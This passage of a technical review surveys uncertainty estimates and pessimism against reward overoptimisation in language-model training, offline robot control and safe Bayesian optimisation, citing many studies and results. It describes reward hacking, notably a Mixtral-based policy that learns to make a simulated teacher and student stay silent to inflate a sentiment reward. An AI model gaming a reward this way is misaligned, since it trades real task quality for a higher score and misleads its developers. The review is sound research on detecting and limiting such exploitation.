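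The language models were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and models from Skywork, a series based on Qwen3 and already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The two methods that adapt the language model itself were tested only up to 4 billion parameters. Training used three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. The final test was RewardBench, a public collection of answer pairs with a known preference in chat, safety and reasoning.

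The benchmark tests a reward's error bar indirectly, by converting it into bounds on preferences, because nobody observes the true reward of an answer. Suppose answer A scores 1 ± 0.5 and answer B scores 0 ± 0.5. A standard model of preferences calculates the probability that A wins as 1/(1 + e^(−difference)), where the difference is A's score minus B's. The difference here is 1, so A should win 73% of the time. The difference could be as low as 0 or as high as 2, so the bounds on this probability are 50% and 88%.

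*RewardUQ* sorts pairs into bins by lower bound and measures how far the average bound in each bin exceeds the share of pairs in which people preferred the first answer. The weighted average of these excesses is the bound error. Bounds that are too wide cost nothing on this measure, so the benchmark also counts a prediction as confident only if the two answers' intervals do not overlap. Its ranking score rewards confident right predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

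score = CT/[w + 0.2(1 − w)] − CF/[(1 − w) + 0.2w]

Here w is the share of pairs the model ranks correctly, CT is the share of all pairs it ranks confidently and correctly, and CF is the share of all pairs it ranks confidently but incorrectly. If a model ranks 80% of pairs correctly and is confident about half of those and a fifth of the rest, its score is 0.40/0.84 − 0.04/0.36 = 0.37.

The linear method scored best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it after training on the first dataset. The starting model affected scores more than the choice of method did. Methods that used frozen features did much better with Skywork than with plain Qwen3, while the two that adapted the language model depended less on the starting model. Gains diminished as models got larger, which *RewardUQ* attributes to greater overconfidence.

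For Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, calibration error stayed below 0.1 and bound error below 0.01 with all four methods. Across all the models, bound error was typically below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of small networks at 32 billion parameters. These figures are encouraging, although the developers chose settings partly for low calibration and bound error on separate validation data.

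A small bound error can still hide serious failures, because the bounds may be slightly too high on many pairs or completely wrong on a few. If the model were certain that A is better in 2% of pairs and people always preferred B in those pairs, they would add only 0.01 to the bound error, because the test counts each pair in both orders. The difference matters for a policy that can find and repeat answers whose bounds are completely wrong.

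None of the answers in RewardBench came from a policy trained against the reward models under test. The benchmark's designers deliberately left this out to judge the uncertainty estimates separately from the complications of training. But a policy in training moves towards answers with high scores, and averages measured beforehand can mislead once the reward models' errors affect which answers are selected. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) provides a practical example. A standard ensemble and a more diverse one had similar calibration errors on test data, 0.496 and 0.481. During policy training, the standard ensemble's σ rose early and then barely distinguished good answers from over-optimised ones, while the diverse ensemble's σ kept rising.

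Ranking quality is hard to measure with real preferences, so *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) uses a synthetic dataset with a known amount of noise. It finds that an ensemble's σ predicts the reward model's error moderately well, and better in larger ensembles. With real human data, using σ to choose which comparisons to collect gave no significant improvement over ordinary collection. The σ values contained some information about error, but not enough to help with a task that depends on finding the most uncertain cases.

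### Errors where a planner goes

The measurement closest to the shift an optimiser causes comes from simulated robots. In model-based offline reinforcement learning, the system uses recorded data to train a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. It then trains a policy on sequences of steps predicted by the model. A policy can get high predicted rewards by going where the model is wrong, so designers subtract a penalty from the reward, based on how much an ensemble of dynamics models disagree or how much noise they estimate.

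In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared six such penalties with the model's true error on two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. In their first test, called transfer, they trained the models on data from one policy and checked them on data from others.

For the second test, they trained policies inside the model without any penalty and kept the five whose imagined returns most exceeded their real ones. They recorded the penalty at every step of these policies' rollouts. They then loaded each imagined state and action into the simulator and compared the model's prediction with the state the simulator produced. The table gives the rank correlation between penalty and squared error.

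| Penalty | HalfCheetah, transfer | HalfCheetah, rollouts | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Largest disagreement between two members | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest noise estimate from any member | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
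| KL divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

On HalfCheetah, the correlation for the ensemble standard deviation fell from 0.82 to 0.61 when the data came from exploitative policies. If penalties and errors were jointly normal, the penalty would rank a random pair of steps correctly about 81% of the time in the first case and 72% in the second. The correlation did not fall on Hopper, so exploitation does not always damage the ranking. The last two penalties were nearly useless on HalfCheetah, although published algorithms had used both.

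Lu and colleagues also found that large errors came in sudden spikes, from which a rollout could recover, so they tested how well each penalty detected the worst steps. For the worst 1%, the ensemble standard deviation had an AUROC of 0.93 but an average precision of only 0.25, meaning that about three in four alarms were false, averaged over possible alarm thresholds. The penalties were better at detecting errors than at detecting distance from the data, and sometimes stayed low far from the data where the model was still accurate. A real uncertainty estimate could have this advantage over a KL penalty.

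A rank correlation doesn't measure scale, so if every σ were ten times too small, the correlations in the table would be the same, but the lower confidence bounds would be far too high. Lu and colleagues chose the measure partly because it doesn't depend on scale, since designers multiply the penalty by a tuned weight anyway. That weight may not suit a different design. Penalties that take the largest value across the ensemble tend to grow with the ensemble, so a weight tuned for seven models may be wrong for twelve. The standard deviation changed much less with ensemble size.

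Even a well-tuned weight would leave much of the error unexplained. The Pearson correlation between the ensemble standard deviation and squared error was 0.52 on HalfCheetah rollouts and 0.55 on Hopper rollouts, so a linear fit would account for only about 27% to 30% of the variation in squared error. Squared error is also an imperfect guide to lost reward, because a small mistake about a robot's balance may matter more than a large one about its position.

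The policies in this test exploited the dynamics model but were not penalised for a high σ. In actual use, the penalty is part of the policy's objective, so training favours steps where the model is too optimistic and σ is too small. The correlations on those steps could be lower than those Lu and colleagues measured.

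## Experiments with language models and imperfect reward models

In robot experiments, Lu and colleagues measured σ along the paths of policies that had exploited a model's errors. Researchers can run a similar test with a language model by training it to get high scores from a reward model, or using the scores to pick among its answers, and then judging the results by a better standard. That standard can be a larger reward model, another language model acting as a judge, or the known answer to a mathematics problem.

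### The gold-reward design

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced the design that many later studies copied, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). It has four steps:

1. Take a large reward model, called the gold model, and treat its scores as the true reward.
2. Let the gold model label pairs of answers, and train a smaller proxy model on those labels.
3. Optimise a policy against the proxy, through best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning.
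4. Score the policy's answers with the gold model at different KL divergences from the reference policy.

The proxy score kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference policy, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this pattern overoptimisation. For best-of-N sampling, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve

gain in gold score ≈ c₁d − c₂d², where d = √KL

and the constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = c₁/(2c₂) and is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence.

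Later studies reproduced the rise and fall. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found it with a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion. The study trained its policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm widely used for this purpose. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* found it with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, in both dialogue and summarisation.

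The design doesn't require people to rate each new policy's answers, but it leaves out an important kind of error. The gold labels are correct by definition, so the proxy's errors come only from limited data, limited capacity and random variation in training. Human raters also make systematic errors. If they tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, every reward model trained on their ratings may learn that preference. A gold model trained on such ratings would learn it too, and the experiment would count confident wrong answers as an improvement. This omission favours ensembles, because random variation in training makes their members disagree, while systematic errors in the labels do not.

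### Ensembles and their shared errors

Coste and colleagues tested their ensembles with the gold-reward design. In their largest best-of-N tests, they drew 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Picking the best of 12,500 gives a KL divergence of at most ln 12,500 − 1, or about 8.4 nats.

Best-of-N sampling showed no overoptimisation when answers were scored by the lowest score in the ensemble or by the average minus a variance penalty. The plain average did lead to overoptimisation when 25% of the training labels were flipped. With PPO, both pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. This is probably because PPO can move much further than 8.4 nats from the initial model and keeps searching for answers that every ensemble member overrates. For every KL coefficient tested, both rules did at least as well as a single reward model, and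 the results held across different model and dataset sizes.

Coste and colleagues used gold scores to compare the rules, including the variance rule, which has a tunable weight. A good gold score shows that the whole procedure worked on that task, but not that σ matched the errors or that the same weight would suit another task. The lowest-score rule gave similar results without such a weight, so tuning cannot explain all of the benefit.

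Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions about best-of-N sampling and PPO in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Ensembles whose members were pre-trained separately did better than ensembles that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. But neither kind eliminated the problem, because the members shared some errors and disagreed little on answers they all overrated. Hahami and colleagues cite the paper's further finding that the lowest-score rule can do worse than the average when the ensemble is too small or its members are too alike.

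Suppose each member's error has a standard deviation of 1, and any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.9. The spread within the ensemble, σ, is then only √(1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.32, while the average of a large ensemble still has an error of √0.9 ≈ 0.95. An interval of two σ on either side of the average contains the true value about 50% of the time instead of 95%. A larger b would restore the coverage but would not correct the ranking of answers, because σ is no larger for answers with a big shared error than for answers with a small one.

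Ensembles that use less compute probably share more errors. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* tests a single reward model with three final scoring layers instead of three separate models. This also reduced overoptimisation across three seeds. But the three scores depend on the same internal features, so they may all miss a problem that those features do not represent.

### Comparing σ with the error during training

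Gold scores also allow a direct check on σ, because the gap between the proxy and gold scores is the proxy's error. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* checks σ this way on answers collected every ten steps during PPO training. The paper computes its own σ by applying the formula from the linear theory of offline learning to the last layer of the reward model. Extending that theory's guarantee to reward models requires assuming an infinitely wide network.

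This σ generally rose as the gap between proxy and gold scores widened, on both dialogue and summaries. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, roughly equal in total size to the single reward model, did worse. On summaries, its σ did not rise consistently with the gap, even with five members. As in the robot experiments, training did not penalize σ, and the check does little to show which b would make the bounds valid.

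AdvPO, the method built on this σ, searches for the one setting of the last-layer weights that is worst for the policy as a whole, whereas the usual lower confidence bound takes the worst case for each answer separately and can therefore combine worst cases that contradict each other. Suppose answer A is worth 1 + w and answer B is worth 1 − w, where w is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The lower bound for each answer is 0, but this requires w to be −1 for A and 1 for B. A policy that gives each answer half of the time averages 1 whatever w is. AdvPO also measures the policy's reward relative to a set of reference answers.

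The same work also tested AdvPO outside the gold-reward design, using reward models trained on human preferences. It compared the resulting policies' answers using a combination of GPT-4 and human judgments. The table gives wins and losses, and most of the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Comparison | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPO against PPO | 31.0% to 20.0% | 75% to 18% |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference answers | 35.5% to 25.0% | 55% to 39% |
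| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5% to 30.5% | 74% to 17% |
| PPO with a penalty for each answer's σ, against PPO | 33.5% to 27.0% | 50% to 30% |
| The same penalty, against one based on the 3-billion ensemble | 39.5% to 31.0% | 64% to 26% |

Much of AdvPO's advantage on summaries seems to come from the reference answers, since the margin over PPO falls from 57 points to 16 when PPO uses them too. The last row is better evidence about σ, because the two policies used the same kind of penalty and the one whose σ had tracked the error better also produced better answers.

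### Making the KL penalty depend on uncertainty

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, combine the uncertainty and KL penalties. They trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that the scores for a single answer varied widely. Their version of PPO therefore maximises

r̂(x) − σ²(x) × log[π(x)/π_ref(x)]

so that raising an answer's probability costs more when its score is uncertain. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best policy:

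π(x) = π_ref(x) × exp[(r̂(x) − κ)/σ²(x) − 1]

The constant κ makes the probabilities add up to one. (The printed formula omits κ, which is correct only if σ is the same for every answer.) As σ grows, an answer's probability tends to 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability, whatever its score, whereas under an ordinary lower confidence bound it would keep falling towards zero. This method therefore keeps the policy fairly close to the reference policy where the reward model's uncertainty is high, and it is safe only if the reference policy is safe.

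In their most realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using the average and variance of ten reward models. They trained 80 policies with the new penalty and 80 with an ordinary KL penalty, then scored all of them with a larger reward model. The average scores were similar, at 0.34 and 0.31. But 29% of the policies trained with the KL penalty did no better than the reference policy, compared with 5% of those trained with the new penalty. This difference matters to a developer who can do only one training run, because the average score doesn't show the risk of a bad one.

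In six other tests, a language model such as Gemini 2.0 Flash gave each text a range of scores. Training used a random score from that range, and the midpoint served as the true reward. The share of policies that did no better than the reference policy fell in every test, in one case from 36% to 7% and in another only from 48% to 41%. The reported σ is correct by construction here, so these tests show how much an accurate σ can help but not whether a real reward model can produce one.

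A stronger average penalty may also explain part of the benefit. If a text's range is 20 points wide, σ² is 20²/12, or about 33, and the log ratio is weighted about 33 times as heavily as in the ordinary objective. Policies that stay closer to the reference policy would vary less. When Banerjee and colleagues narrowed the scale from 1–100 to 1–10, the ordinary policies' variance fell from 4.5 to 1.8 times that of the new ones. They attribute this to smaller differences in σ between answers, but the average penalty shrank as well. A comparison with a constant penalty of the same average size would help separate the two explanations.

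Hahami and colleagues describe several other recent approaches, including one that learns a distribution of rewards for each answer and optimises its lower quantiles, and a 2026 method that sends cases with an uncertain reward to a stronger language model for judgment. They also point out that reward models usually learn from a single label per pair of answers, so a pair where 51% of people prefer the first answer can get the same label as a pair where 99% do. To improve calibration, they recommend training on the percentages instead, with a Brier score as the loss.

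### Mixtral with a limited KL budget

A KL penalty requires a good reference policy rather than an uncertainty estimate σ. Cohen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning would exploit a language model's uncertainty about how people behave, as their theorem on unprecedented events suggests it would.

In the experiment, the policy writes a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the base model of Mixtral, an open language model, writes the student's. The base model is also the reference policy. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier gives a reward from 0 to 1 based on how positive the reply is. The episode ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens (word fragments).

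Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but could not find a good coefficient. Once the policy reached a strategy with high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all. They therefore built a network that cannot exceed a set KL budget over the whole episode, and trained policies with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

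With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the classifier gives an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Silence raises the total reward because more short exchanges fit into an episode, and each one is scored. For example, if an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and scores 0.9, six fit into the episode, for a total of 5.4. If a silent exchange takes eight tokens, 32 fit, for a total of 16. The policy also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the policy to change the spacing or reliably keep the student silent, but the policy still used most of it to move towards silence.

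Most of the policies' KL divergence from the base model came from the first few replies. After several empty replies, the base model predicts more of them, so continuing adds little. This resembles the one-time increase in KL divergence in the theorem. A limit of 10 nats allows a policy to always do something that the reference policy does in one of every e^10 (about 22,000) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding to a student with silence. If they are right, the trained policy was more than 10 nats from the human behaviour the base model imitates, even though it was within 10 nats of the base model.

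GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat policy | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat policy | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat policies | 10-nat policy, 82.3% | 10-nat policy, 85.7% |

Lengthening the episodes did not reduce the share of empty replies, even though the same total KL budget then allowed less divergence per token. The share stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20 nats, because more of the conversation took place after the switch. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should limit the total KL divergence rather than the amount per token.

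The evidence comes from only three runs with 20 nats and four with 10, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the four because its policy had not learned to earn much reward. The reward measures only sentiment, and an automated judge decided which transcripts were better. The experiment also doesn't test the theory's claim that high-reward behaviour is simple because a short program can search for it, since silence is simple for other reasons.

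An ensemble of sentiment classifiers would probably not have prevented this outcome. An empty reply really is neutral, so the classifiers would tend to agree on its score. The fault lies in using summed sentiment scores to measure good teaching, and every classifier in the ensemble would have contributed to that same sum.

### Best-of-N sampling with known answers

Huang and colleagues compared ordinary best-of-N sampling with their χ² method on mathematics problems with known answers, so they needed no gold model or judge. Their main test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They generated about 20,000 answers per problem with each language model, drew samples from these, and counted an answer as correct if its final number was correct.

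With a weak reward model, the accuracy of best-of-N sampling rose and then fell as N grew, while the χ² method's accuracy hardly ever fell. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference policy at N = 8,192. OASST is a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, and ArmoRM is a stronger one with about 8 billion.

| Reference policy | OASST, best-of-N | OASST, χ² | ArmoRM, best-of-N | ArmoRM, χ² |
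|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.61 | +0.87 | +13.12 | +12.44 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.06 | +0.25 | +5.87 | +4.79 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.10 | +4.15 | +63.69 | +53.19 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.35 | +5.20 | +30.49 | +29.66 |

Pessimism prevented losses with the weak reward model but brought no benefit with the strong one. It lowered Mistral-7B's performance by about ten points, far more than the standard errors of about 1.8. On one problem that Huang and colleagues examined, ArmoRM gave its highest score to a right answer. Best-of-N sampling then picks a right answer if N is large enough, even though many of the other scores are inaccurate. A pessimistic rule cannot take advantage of this without evidence that the top scores are reliable.

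The comparison also favours the χ² method because Huang and colleagues report its results for the best value of β, apparently chosen by accuracy on the same test problems, while keeping N at 8,192 for best-of-N sampling. They found that best-of-N sampling performs about as well when N is tuned too. Their theorem would require setting β according to the reward model's error, but they did not estimate it that way, so the tests do not show whether a designer could set β correctly in advance. In further tests, the χ² method overoptimised less than best-of-N sampling over a range of β values, but avoiding overoptimisation completely usually took some tuning.

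Huang and colleagues expect the χ² method to have a larger advantage over best-of-N sampling on tasks with more finely graded rewards. Suppose the reference policy is right 20% of the time. A policy that gives only the reference policy's right answers, in the same proportions, makes each five times as likely. The average and the largest probability ratio are then both 5, and best-of-N sampling is nearly optimal when the two are equal. If some right answers are much better than others, the largest ratio can far exceed the average, and the theory then predicts that the χ² method will do better. Results on 128 open-ended questions from AlpacaEval were too noisy to confirm this.

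### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, lower the reward model's scores where an optimiser would exploit them, without calculating a σ. They start from an ordinary reward model and repeat these steps:

1. Generate several answers to each prompt, typically 64, and pick the one with the highest score.
2. Adjust the reward model to reduce that answer's score relative to an answer from the reference policy.
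3. In the same adjustment, keep the model's predictions close to the human preferences in the data.

The third step stops the scores from falling without limit, because lowering a high score that the data clearly support makes the predictions worse. But an answer's score can fall with almost no effect on the predictions when the data contain little information about that answer.

Xu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, then judged how often the smaller model's summaries were better than human-written ones.

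| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence from reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model produced very poor summaries, while the pessimistic one produced the best result in the table. Adding a KL penalty to the pessimistic model lowered the win rate by almost five points, probably because the two together were too cautious. This supports the objection that a KL penalty rules out good policies merely because they are unfamiliar. But the practical gain on this task was small, since an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty came within 0.6 points of the best result.

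The gain was clearer on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone. The classifier that labelled the training data also scored the results, as in the gold-reward design. The new method scored 98.3%, compared with 95.0% for the best alternative and 91.8% for PPO with a KL penalty.

Xu and colleagues took the weight on pessimism from earlier work instead of tuning it on these tasks, which makes the results more convincing. They did not check whether the new scores were lower bounds on the true reward. Their theorem assumes realizability and compares the result only with policies that the data cover well.

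Xu and colleagues' result seems to conflict with that of Coste and colleagues, whose ensembles still needed a small KL penalty under PPO. One possible reason is that Xu and colleagues search for overrated answers directly during reward training, while an ensemble detects them only if its members disagree. But that search was narrow, because picking the best of 64 answers moves a policy at most 3.2 nats from the one that generated them. The final summarising policy ended up 114 nats from the reference policy, so its good performance depended on the reward model's pessimism carrying over to answers very different from those used to train it.

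## Simulated experiments in offline control and safe exploration

In a simulator, researchers can see the true result of any action, so they can count a pessimistic system's mistakes without a gold model or a judge. For offline control, they train a policy on recorded data and run it on a simulated robot. For safe exploration, they let an algorithm optimize a function they wrote and count how often it tries an unsafe input. The safe exploration tests are easier than real applications in one respect, because researchers can give the algorithm facts about the function that an engineer would have to guess.

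### Pessimistic targets that raise values

Many offline algorithms get σ from an ensemble of value networks. Each network learns the value of an action from a target, which is the observed reward plus the networks' own estimate of the discounted value of what follows. Each network can have its own target, or all of them can share one pessimistic target computed from the whole ensemble. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) reports that most algorithms use a shared target and shows that this can make the final estimates optimistic.

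With independent targets, each network passes its own errors back from later steps to earlier ones, and the algorithm measures the spread of the networks' predictions at the end. With a shared target, the algorithm measures the spread first and passes the resulting deduction back. The spread is never negative, but the deduction can change sign as it is passed back, because raising the target for one action may lower a network's prediction for another. Similarly, if a straight line is drawn through two points, raising the left-hand point lowers the line everywhere to the right of the other point.

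Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, b = 1 and all rewards are zero. There are three actions:

- P is unfamiliar. The networks' values for it average 0, with a σ of 2.
- R is in the data and leads to P.
- S is not in the data. Each network predicts the negative of its value for R, plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A linear model would do this if S's features were roughly the opposite of R's.

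With independent targets, each network's value for R is 0.9 times its value for P, so the spread for R is 1.8. S has a spread of √(1.8² + 0.5²) = 1.87 and a lower confidence bound of −1.87.

With a shared target, the lower bound for P is −2, so every network learns a value of −1.8 for R. They then all predict about 1.8 for S and differ only by the random error of 0.5, so the lower bound for S is 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3. Without pessimism, the estimate would have been 0. Raising b makes the problem worse, because the bound for S is 1.3b.

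Ghasemipour and colleagues prove the general version for infinitely wide networks. Let the matrix C describe how much the prediction for each following action depends on each recorded target. Let e be the random error that a network keeps from its starting weights. With a discount factor γ, repeated updates multiply errors by B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …, and for b = 1 the penalties are

independent targets: spread of (B × e)

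shared target: B × (spread of e)

The second penalty can be negative because B can have negative entries. Independent targets always give a bound below the ensemble's average, but this bound may still exceed the true value if the networks share an error.

To see how often the sign changes, Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 small simulations with linear models, each with 25 recorded steps, and discarded the simulations in which learning might diverge. In 221 of the remaining simulations, or at least 22% of them, the shared target gave at least one action a bonus instead of a penalty.

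Another test by Ghasemipour and colleagues shows that sharing targets does not always fail. A policy moves steadily to the right along a line, and the data have a gap in the middle. Values should be uncertain to the left of the gap, because the policy still has to cross it, but not to the right. An ensemble of 64 independent networks showed this pattern, and shared targets gave similar lower bounds. When the researchers made the networks very wide in the way the theorem assumes, the spread became very small. The theorem may therefore describe networks with a worse σ than those engineers use.

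### Results on robot benchmarks

Ghasemipour and colleagues compared MSG, their algorithm with independent targets, with versions that share a target. The code differs by only two lines. On 12 datasets from three simple simulated robots, sharing a lower confidence bound among four networks did much worse than MSG, and worse than using a single network. Sharing the lowest of the four estimates did about as well as MSG. But with 64 networks, this version got significantly worse on seven datasets, while MSG's performance did not change. One likely reason is that the lowest of 64 independent normal estimates averages 2.3σ below their mean, compared with 1.0σ for the lowest of four, and the shared target passes the larger deduction back at every step.

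The difference was larger when a four-legged robot had to cross a maze. The robot got a reward only near the goal, and the data contained runs along arbitrary paths, so the policy had to combine parts of different runs. Both shared versions failed completely, with either four or 64 networks. The table compares MSG with the published results of conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning, the previous best method. A score of 100 means reaching the goal every time.

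| Maze and dataset | Conservative Q-learning | Implicit Q-learning | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, "play" | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, "diverse" | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, "play" | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, "diverse" | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

This is good evidence that a better σ can lead to a better policy, since such a small change to how the ensemble learns made the difference between success and failure. It is weaker evidence that σ was the right size, because Ghasemipour and colleagues tried values of 4 and 8 for b and reported whichever did best in the simulator for each maze. A hospital with only past records could not choose b this way.

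On some datasets, MSG also needed a penalty like the one in conservative Q-learning. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that this penalty can be necessary when the data come only from experts, because an ensemble trained without examples of bad actions cannot predict how bad they would be. The penalty also helped with robots whose movements are chaotic, where small departures from the data can be harmful. In the large "play" maze, where the data are varied, the best setting for 64 networks did not use it.

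Ensembles that needed less compute did not work as well. Training 64 separate networks was about a ninth as fast as training one, while training a shared network with 64 output layers was 88% as fast. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested this shared-network design and two others that share most of their weights. The best of them did well on the simple robots, but all three failed in the mazes for most settings. A design similar to the shared network, a reward model with several scoring layers, reduced overoptimisation in language models, so success on one task may not carry over to a harder one.

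More recent work has also found that narrow data can make an ensemble overconfident. *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports low scores for the simulated Hopper robot when the data came wholly or partly from an expert. On these datasets, the value networks agreed too closely about actions outside the data, so their spread was less useful as a measure of uncertainty than on other datasets. Training the networks to disagree more can reduce this problem, but it takes more computation and lowers performance on other datasets. When the robot could collect new data, the spread shrank and the method gradually relied less on imitating recorded behaviour.

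*UNIQ* (2026) addresses a different fault: the typical size of an ensemble's spread varies from task to task. Its algorithm subtracts a multiple of σ from each value and uses conformal prediction to set the scale. This can correct a scale error but not a ranking error. The Hopper data would produce a ranking error if the spread is too small specifically for unfamiliar actions. *UNIQ* cites Ovadia and colleagues' image tests to support its assumption that ensembles disagree more on unfamiliar cases, but the Hopper result shows that this assumption can fail in control tasks.

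### How often SafeOpt breaks its limit

Failure is easier to measure in safe exploration, because a setting is either above or below the safety threshold. Fiedler and colleagues tested SafeOpt, which tries only settings that its confidence band implies are safe, with the common multiplier b = 2 instead of a valid one.

They first tested the band without running SafeOpt. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and created 10,000 noisy datasets for each, with 100 measurements per dataset at points between 0 and 1. They then checked whether the function stayed inside the band everywhere between −2 and 2. On average, a function left the band in 2,727 of its 10,000 datasets.

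The standard deviation of this count was 3,882, close to the maximum of 4,453 for a count between 0 and 10,000 with this average. The band therefore failed almost always for some functions and almost never for others. The lack of data over three quarters of the tested range probably explains much of this. Far from any measurement, the estimate returns to 0 and σ returns to its prior value of 1, so the band runs from −2 to 2. A function with a norm of 10 can take values from −10 to 10, and whether it leaves the band far from the data depends almost entirely on the function rather than the dataset.

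SafeOpt relies on the band mainly near its own trials, so the band can fail far from them without causing an accident. Fiedler and colleagues therefore ran SafeOpt itself on 100 functions, again with b = 2. On the worst function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs tried at least one unsafe setting, and the average across functions was 3.95% of runs. Each run had only 20 trials. An engineer tuning one machine faces one function and does not know whether it is an average case or one of the worst.

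In these tests, the regression used the correct kernel and length scale, and SafeOpt had a valid limit on the function's slope. Errors in the model would add to the risk. When Fiedler and colleagues made the length scale four times too long, even SafeOpt with the theoretical multiplier made unsafe trials. They report a rate of 12.57% across all runs but 943 in 10,000 (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures are inconsistent, since the worst function cannot have a lower rate than the average, but both are far above the 1% that the theory allowed.

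### Valid multipliers and Lipschitz-only optimisation

The most direct fix is to use the valid multiplier, which requires an upper bound on the function's norm. Fiedler and colleagues knew the norm because they had generated the functions. The table shows the results of giving SafeOpt the correct norm, one that was too small and one that was too large. LoSBO is their alternative algorithm. The last column shows how far the chosen setting was above the safety threshold, as a percentage of the best possible result.

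| Version | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, b = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
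| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

With the correct norm, SafeOpt made no unsafe trials, but in 30% of runs it never started exploring. The norm is one term in the multiplier b, so b is at least 10 here, compared with the common choice of 2. Doubling the assumed norm as a precaution more than doubled the share of runs in which SafeOpt never started exploring.

With an assumed norm of 2.5, the safety guarantee failed even though the average result appeared to satisfy it. The theory promised unsafe trials in at most 1% of runs for each function. The rate across all functions was 0.859%, but the worst function had unsafe trials in 13% of its runs.

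LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, stops using σ to decide what is safe. After measuring a value y at setting x, it adds a new setting x′ to the safe set if

y − E − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h

where E is the largest possible measurement error, L is the largest possible slope and h is the safety threshold. This is SafeOpt's rule with y − E in place of the lower end of the band. For example, if h = 0, y = 0.5, E = 0.1 and L = 2, all settings within 0.2 of x are safe. This holds with certainty for any kernel and any b. LoSBO still uses σ to choose which safe setting to try next, so an engineer can tune b for speed without affecting safety.

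LoSBO had no unsafe trials and performed better than SafeOpt with the correct norm. Its uncertainty band, with b = 2, was often too narrow, and Fiedler and colleagues suggest that this optimism made its search more effective. On theoretical grounds, Buckman and colleagues favour penalties based on real uncertainty, but here a distance-based rule performed better because the valid uncertainty band was so wide.

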